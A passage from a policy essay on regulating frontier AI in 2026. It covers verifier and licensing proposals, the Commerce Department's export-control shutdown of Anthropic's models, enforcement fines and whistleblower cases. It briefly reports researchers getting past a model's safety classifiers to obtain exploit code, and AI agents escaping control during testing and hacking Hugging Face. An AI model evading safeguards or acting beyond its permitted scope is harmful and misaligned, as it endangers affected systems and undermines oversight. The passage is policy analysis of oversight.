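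Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk:

B > p × L

B is the value of the benefits, p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the damage it would do. Suppose Heron's benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. Heron passes if p is below 2 percent. The formula makes clear what the verifiers have to judge, but one might estimate p at 0.1 percent and another at 5 percent, and nobody could run a trial to settle the disagreement.

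Fathom, an advocate of private verification, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a law could. The government could also revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its license by showing that it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness. However, the developer chooses and pays the verifier. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

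The bill also has a large gap. As Sexton points out, it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should come out, so it doesn't create an approval system like the FDA's. Instead, a verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

The bill's scope is also uncertain. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, which officials may raise but not lower. A changed model needs a new report if the change is "substantial", which the bill defines partly as a change that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition is nearly circular, and the bill leaves the criteria to officials.

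Thomas would instead create an industry body that every frontier developer must join. Its own staff would test models before release or internal use, and a government agency would approve its rules. A levy on compute providers would fund it, so it could pay engineers what companies pay them. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board, as they do at FINRA, by 12 to 10. Thomas also wants a board the president can't dismiss, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

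| | CAISI | Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Thomas's industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government staff | Companies that the developer hires | The body's own staff |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | Compute providers, through a levy |
| Who can stop a model | CAISI, if Congress gives it the power | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The body before release; mainly its supervisor afterward |
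| Main weakness | Small budget and direct political control | Verifiers depend on developers for income | Industry influence and constitutional doubts |

Under a proposal published by the Cato Institute, private experts would test models, and a federal agency would have the final say on any decision that could block one. This seems the most promising arrangement, because the testers could be well paid while an accountable official made the decision. But the official would need enough expert staff to notice a poor test, so the government would still need a stronger CAISI.

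None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as pending in committee. The White House drafted an order to set up an industry body, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In October the administration and several companies announced voluntary commitments instead. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes them as a path toward self-regulation.

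### Legal limits in the United States

A president probably couldn't create a full licensing system without Congress. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect an agency to show that Congress clearly gave it power over matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that AI licensing would need a new statute.

The agency would then have to write detailed rules. Agencies normally have to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and companies can challenge the result in court. This process is slow, and Mark and Scher consider the delay the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers could wait up to a year after the first suitable verifier is licensed before hiring one. If officials and developers used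 all the time allowed, the first assessment would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law.

Licensing may also restrict speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which require people to get permission before they publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required an export license to publish an encryption program. A district court held that the program's source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. But the panel limited its decision to code that people read, and the appeals court later withdrew the opinion, so it doesn't bind other judges.

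Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It probably also protects what people write with a model's help, so a developer could argue that blocking a release restricts users' speech. They expect a licensing law to survive a court challenge if it has the procedures the Supreme Court described in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that licensed films. A censor must decide quickly and justify any refusal, and courts must be able to review the refusal promptly.

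The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have similar protections. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The developer can then go to court. A licensing agency that could leave an application unanswered for a year would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. A ban on publishing AI research would be even harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

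Mark and Scher are less worried about due process, the requirement that the government treat people fairly before taking away something they are entitled to. They advise Congress to state exactly what a license entitles a company to do and when that right begins.

An industry body faces a separate problem, because the Constitution limits how much government power private groups can hold. Thomas would deal with this by having the supervising agency approve every rule and hear appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the government had reviewed the decision, which suggests that such review matters. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that it isn't enough, because people who enforce federal law must be properly appointed officers and FINRA's staff are not.

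Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a court case involving FINRA, so this is one side's view of an unsettled question. If the courts accept the argument, they could strike down an AI regulator with the same structure along with FINRA. CAISI could avoid the problem if a properly appointed official made its licensing decisions.

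## What happened when Washington held back models in 2026?

Congress hasn't passed an AI licensing law, but in June 2026 the Trump administration took two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours. It used its power over exports, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### A voluntary framework

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The Next Web reported that an early draft would have required developers to submit models for review 90 days before release. Trump rejected that draft on May 21 over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

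Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, relies on developers to cooperate instead. Under its Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

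According to the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license. But that disclaimer covers only that section. A later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The June 12 letter

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. A small group of partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block risky requests). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got around these safeguards and used Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

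At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, after the government had learned of Amazon's findings, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News reported in News Times (2026) that it had seen a copy. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

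The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute.

Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

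OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public, but on June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government toward a general release. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

### How an export rule stopped a release at home

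American export rules cover know-how as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, this counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". BIS can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first.

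BIS had used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter didn't forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. If the company had been able to check every customer's citizenship or residency, it could have kept both models running for those who qualified. A future developer with such checks could continue its domestic release after receiving the same letter.

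Anthropic received very little legal process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and didn't need any (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, so a routine shipment may get more government scrutiny than a model's worldwide withdrawal.

A company can ask BIS to reconsider a decision, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the law that normally lets courts review agency actions. A company can still argue in court that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated, so no court had to rule on its case before the models returned.

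### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legal basis was open to challenge. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce cited the 2018 act's provision on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation that lets BIS require licenses by letter.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter covered people from every country and didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and what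 would persuade it to lift the restriction (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

Commerce faces a harder problem because Fable's users never receive the model. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January, the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

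The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes work backward from ordinary finished software to something like its original code, yet the rules don't treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face and suggested that some answers, such as instructions needed to use a cyber weapon, might be controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify cutting foreigners off from everything else Fable does, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate dangerous answers from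 the rest.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the restriction on June 23. It argued, among other things, that the models were "informational materials", a category Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

### Two accounts of the danger

Administration officials said they had used export controls only after Anthropic refused to cooperate. One told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein reports, a trusted partner had demonstrated a way to make Fable help operate a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

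Anthropic considered the problem minor. It tested the technique in Amazon's report and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If those results are right, attackers could still get nearly all the same help from other models after Fable was taken off the market.

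Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's technique had revealed by then. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. An official could reasonably worry that a small hole in the safeguards would lead to a larger one, and prefer to keep the model offline for a few weeks while experts investigated.

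But the government gave different reasons for the delay. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. Fixing Fable's safeguards wouldn't have met that condition. Defenders who were using Mythos to find flaws also lost access to it because of the letter, although Amazon's report concerned Fable.

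The role of CAISI, the government's AI testing center, is unclear too. Kessler told Congress that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such evaluations. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Without seeing CAISI's assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the government overruled its own experts, knew something Anthropic left out, or acted before the tests were finished.

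Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests. A 99 percent block rate would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also relies on several other safeguards, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such attacks. If so, a government that demanded a complete fix would never let the model return.

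Officials needed a way to decide how serious a weakness has to be before they act. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this would help officials explain their decisions, but a government should test any scale written by the companies it oversees before adopting it.

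### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August and discussed it with leading companies at the White House, but decided not to publish it. According to sources cited in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

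Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued on September 1 to obtain it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

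On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages, dated from June 25 to September 17, telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model early. So officials began approving early customers the day before OpenAI's limited release, before the framework was finished, and continued for months.

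Protect Democracy had also asked for records on the framework's legal authority. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May 24, which it also withheld. It cited national security, companies' confidential information and the privacy of presidential discussions, among other grounds. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

There is a good case for keeping the hacking test secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, but that doesn't justify hiding the basic procedure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework. A developer could know how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how to contest it without learning anything about the test questions.

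### Voluntary in name

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the government has created a licensing system in practice. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order after the government had shut down Anthropic's models. Conner (2026) made a similar case in *The Many Open Questions*, published in October by Lawfare, a legal publication.

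OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since helping the government can be good for business and OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns. But Kessler's testimony supports Conner's interpretation. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A threat to use export controls on companies that skip the review makes it hardly voluntary.

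The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reached much the same conclusion but focused on the lack of a standard for release. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the informal system worse. A formal agency has to base its decisions on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

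Conner and Cato are right that this was licensing in practice for the leading American developers of closed models. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a license to serve foreigners, and OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. The government treated the two companies differently, perhaps because of how they responded to it rather than how dangerous their models were. Rozenshtein noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to justify if those abilities were the concern.

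Conner and Anthropic both support letting the government block dangerous models. Conner accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, and wants Congress to create a temporary power with public disclosure and court review. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive called for a power to block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

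### Other powers, and a developer that refuses

The government could try other laws. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written before the 2026 dispute, ranks the Defense Production Act first. Biden's 2023 order used that law to make developers report on their models. The law also lets the president direct scarce materials and services toward national defense, so the government could in theory reserve chips for developers that met its safety conditions. That would be a more aggressive use of this power than any before, and presidents haven't used it at all since the end of the Cold War. The law was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

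Emergency economic powers can restrict foreigners' dealings with American companies, and the Treasury has already used them to limit some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred their use against informational materials, which is why Legion Legaltech wanted the models to count as informational materials. The memo also lists the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers and conditions on federal funding. It concludes that existing laws can't support a complete system for licensing AI.

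The government didn't need a complete system in June. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with machines that have serial numbers. Fable had a similar chokepoint, because every customer had to go through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic is also an American company with offices, employees and contracts that the government could threaten. Anthropic turned both models off in under seven hours, far faster than any of the agencies in the previous section could have reviewed them.

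If Anthropic had ignored the letter, Commerce would probably have had to go to court, where a judge might have asked whether using a chatbot is an export at all. Commerce could also have sent letters to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Anthropic's models through their clouds. Letters to cloud providers might work against a defiant startup, but not against a developer that runs its own data centers abroad. They also wouldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

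Export controls are also a poor way to restrict a model that a company uses only internally. A letter like Lutnick's could keep foreign employees from using such a model, but their American colleagues could still use it to develop the next one.

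## Are violations caught and punished?

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June letter within hours. Officials would have quickly noticed a violation, and they had threatened criminal penalties in the letter. Most AI rules are easier to break without being noticed. A developer that skips a safety test or fails to report an incident may expect that nobody will find out and that any fine would be small.

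The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition for deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish a violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose Alder's published safety framework promises another week of tests before Heron's release, and skipping them would add $20 million in profit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even if Alder were certain to receive the maximum penalty, it would still gain $19 million by skipping the tests. If the state catches one such violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million to deter Alder.

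### Fines and a large developer's income

According to its securities filing, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The EU's fines are much larger. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed daily fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

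| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 8 or 23 minutes |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | $250,000 per violation per day | 2 minutes for each day of violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of yearly turnover | 11 days |

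A percentage fine grows with the company, but with a delay, because the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be $5.6 billion and a 3 percent fine would be $168 million, less than the company's current average daily revenue.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company gains from a violation, though. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and it would have made nearly all of its sales whether or not it filed a report on time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and many of these duties are cheap to meet. If a report costs $200,000 to prepare and the state catches one missing report in four, a $1 million fine has an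 expected cost of $250,000, so filing is cheaper. SB 53's penalty is probably large enough to deter neglected paperwork, but it is far too small to deter a violation that brings a release forward by weeks.

Bad publicity can cost a company more than either kind of fine. Losing 1 percent of a quarter's sales to a scandal would cost Anthropic $170 million. But the fear of publicity also gives companies a stronger reason to hide violations.

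Courts can order a company to give up the profits from a violation, but that alone isn't enough to deter violations, because the company keeps the profits whenever it isn't caught. If Alder has a one-in-four chance of losing its $20 million, it still gains $15 million on average by skipping the tests. An order to change how the company works may deter more, particularly if complying would slow its research for months.

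### New York City's law on hiring software

The best measurements of compliance with an AI rule come from New York City, which began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use such a tool to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

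The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits, much as a job applicant might. The students found audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent.

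The other 373 may not have broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the software's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can argue that its tool does none of these things, and it doesn't have to file that argument with anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over coverage "unfettered". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

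Employers also have a reason to use that discretion. The law doesn't require them to fix a disparity, but a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.75 in a discrimination lawsuit. American agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. For an employer with a bad result, the risk of a lawsuit may well outweigh the risk of an unlikely $1,500 fine.

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the city's AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies the department had examined, where the department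 had found one. If all 17 were real, the department caught about 6 percent of them.

An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to about $547,000. With a 6 percent chance of paying, the expected cost is about $33,000. For most employers, the expected cost was much lower, because the department relied heavily on complaints and did little to look for violations itself. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department also had trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. The employers that disclosed least were the safest from complaints, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists.

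The department could also lose track of the complaints it did receive. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent intake of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate checks of the audits themselves. Even a better department would find the audits hard to check, because the city's rules, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

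The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. More inspections will help, but inspectors still need to know where to look. The EU deals with this by making providers register, in its high-risk database, even the systems they consider exempt. If New York employers had to file a short explanation for each tool they considered exempt, the department could check a random sample.

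### The EU AI Office's first requests

The European Commission's AI Office deals with far fewer companies than New York's inspectors do and has much stronger powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026) lists the articles of the AI Act that let the office demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The office can also have a model taken off the market.

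The AI Office began enforcement by sending providers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. But Mills dates the requests to September 1, and says they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

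By October, the break-ins by AI agents had become the first real test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, though the Act may not cover future incidents. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The attack began three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine anyone over it.

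Officials need evidence before they can punish a company, so the absence of fines in the first few months wouldn't be alarming. But the Commission's other technology cases suggest a much longer wait. It opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A frontier developer may replace its leading model several times in that period.

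National authorities, which police most high-risk systems, are further behind. 高雅 cites a European Parliament briefing reporting that only eight of the 27 member states had named their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

### California sues without its AI law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while the state checks what they say. The Hugging Face attack showed how little evidence the law could require. The state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader 2024 bill instead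 of vetoing it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Attorney General Rob Bonta used laws older than SB 53. He announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November, four months after the attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

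Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict safeguards while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

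The older laws may cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would have. The unfair-competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. But Bonta has to persuade a court that a testing accident is a public nuisance, and OpenAI can contest that for years. A law that plainly required companies to report such incidents would have given the state a much simpler case.

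### China's campaigns

China's internet regulator acts against far more products than any Western agency. It reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of its 2025 campaign against AI abuses, and 14,000 in the first phase of its 2026 campaign. The regulator doesn't need to win a lawsuit first, and it can often act through an app store or platform that already has to obey it.

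The number of products the regulator acted against doesn't show what share of violations it catches, because nobody knows how many violations there were. A company may also fix its product during an enforcement campaign and let compliance slip afterwards.

Removing a product can be a heavy penalty for a small company with one app. Fines matter more for the largest companies. In 2022 the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for violating data and security laws, which is more than a thousand times SB 53's maximum for one violation. But Didi's case was about personal data, so it doesn't show that the regulator would do the same over an unsafe model.

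### Staff and budgets

The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole AI Office has well over 100. If Mills's count is right, the unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request, and some of those companies have many models.

CAISI's yearly budget is $15 million, about what Anthropic takes in every two hours. BIS also has too few people to check chips abroad. China's regulator spreads its AI work across national and provincial offices and outside contractors, so a figure for its headquarters alone would understate its capacity.

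A small agency can still deter violations if it deals with few companies and each of them expects close attention. Thirty-six evaluators could learn a lot about five frontier developers, but not about every company above the EU's compute threshold. The agency therefore has to choose its cases well, and it depends on tips and reports to do so.

### Incident reports and audits

An agency can learn of a breach from the company itself, but a company has little financial reason to report something embarrassing if the penalty for hiding it is small. Suppose reporting an incident would cost Alder $30 million in lost business, and Alder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the incident will come out anyway. Hiding it has an expected cost of $3 million in lost business plus a tenth of the fine, so reporting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $270 million. Keeping reports confidential would change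 the calculation more easily than raising fines, because Alder would lose less business by reporting.

Victims can also report violations if they notice them. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but most of the other organizations in the 2026 cases didn't. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on someone else's model, and whistleblowers. The channel for companies may be especially useful, because a business that has built its product on Heron can tell when Alder's documentation is missing or wrong. But it may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

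Audits can find breaches that nobody has reported if auditors have access to enough information. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose to bring in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs a stronger system of outside assessment and more information about serious incidents to verify what companies tell the state.

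### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know of a violation before officials do. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 53 protects employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same problem may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report a suspected violation to the authorities, but that law helps less with AI because some of the most worrying model behavior doesn't clearly break any law.

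Rewards could make up for some of the risk whistleblowers take. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. A single SB 53 penalty can't exceed $1 million, so a 30 percent reward would be at most $300,000, which may not tempt someone who could lose a well-paid job and valuable shares.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell a safety disclosure from a breach of confidence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. A week later OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the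 firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

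OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. A company can have good reasons to restrict what information it shares, even with an outside evaluator it invited. SB 53 might not have settled the matter either, because it protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and doesn't mention outside evaluators.

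The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety. Even a small effect would matter. If each of the 100 employees in the earlier example had a 0.5 percent chance of coming forward in a year instead of 1 percent, the chance that anyone does would fall from 63 percent to 39 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be about 10 percent.

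If outside evaluators had a legal right of access, as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act, detecting violations would depend less on employees' courage. A researcher who answered a verifier's questions would be carrying out the company's legal duty, so the company would find it harder to treat the answers as a breach of trust.

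## Can companies or politicians bend the agency to their interests?

An agency with good evidence that a company broke the rules may still decide not to act. Its officials may rely on the company for information, hope to work there, or answer to a president who likes the company's chief executive. A president who dislikes the chief executive could also push the agency to act against the company without good reason.

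### Stigler's theory

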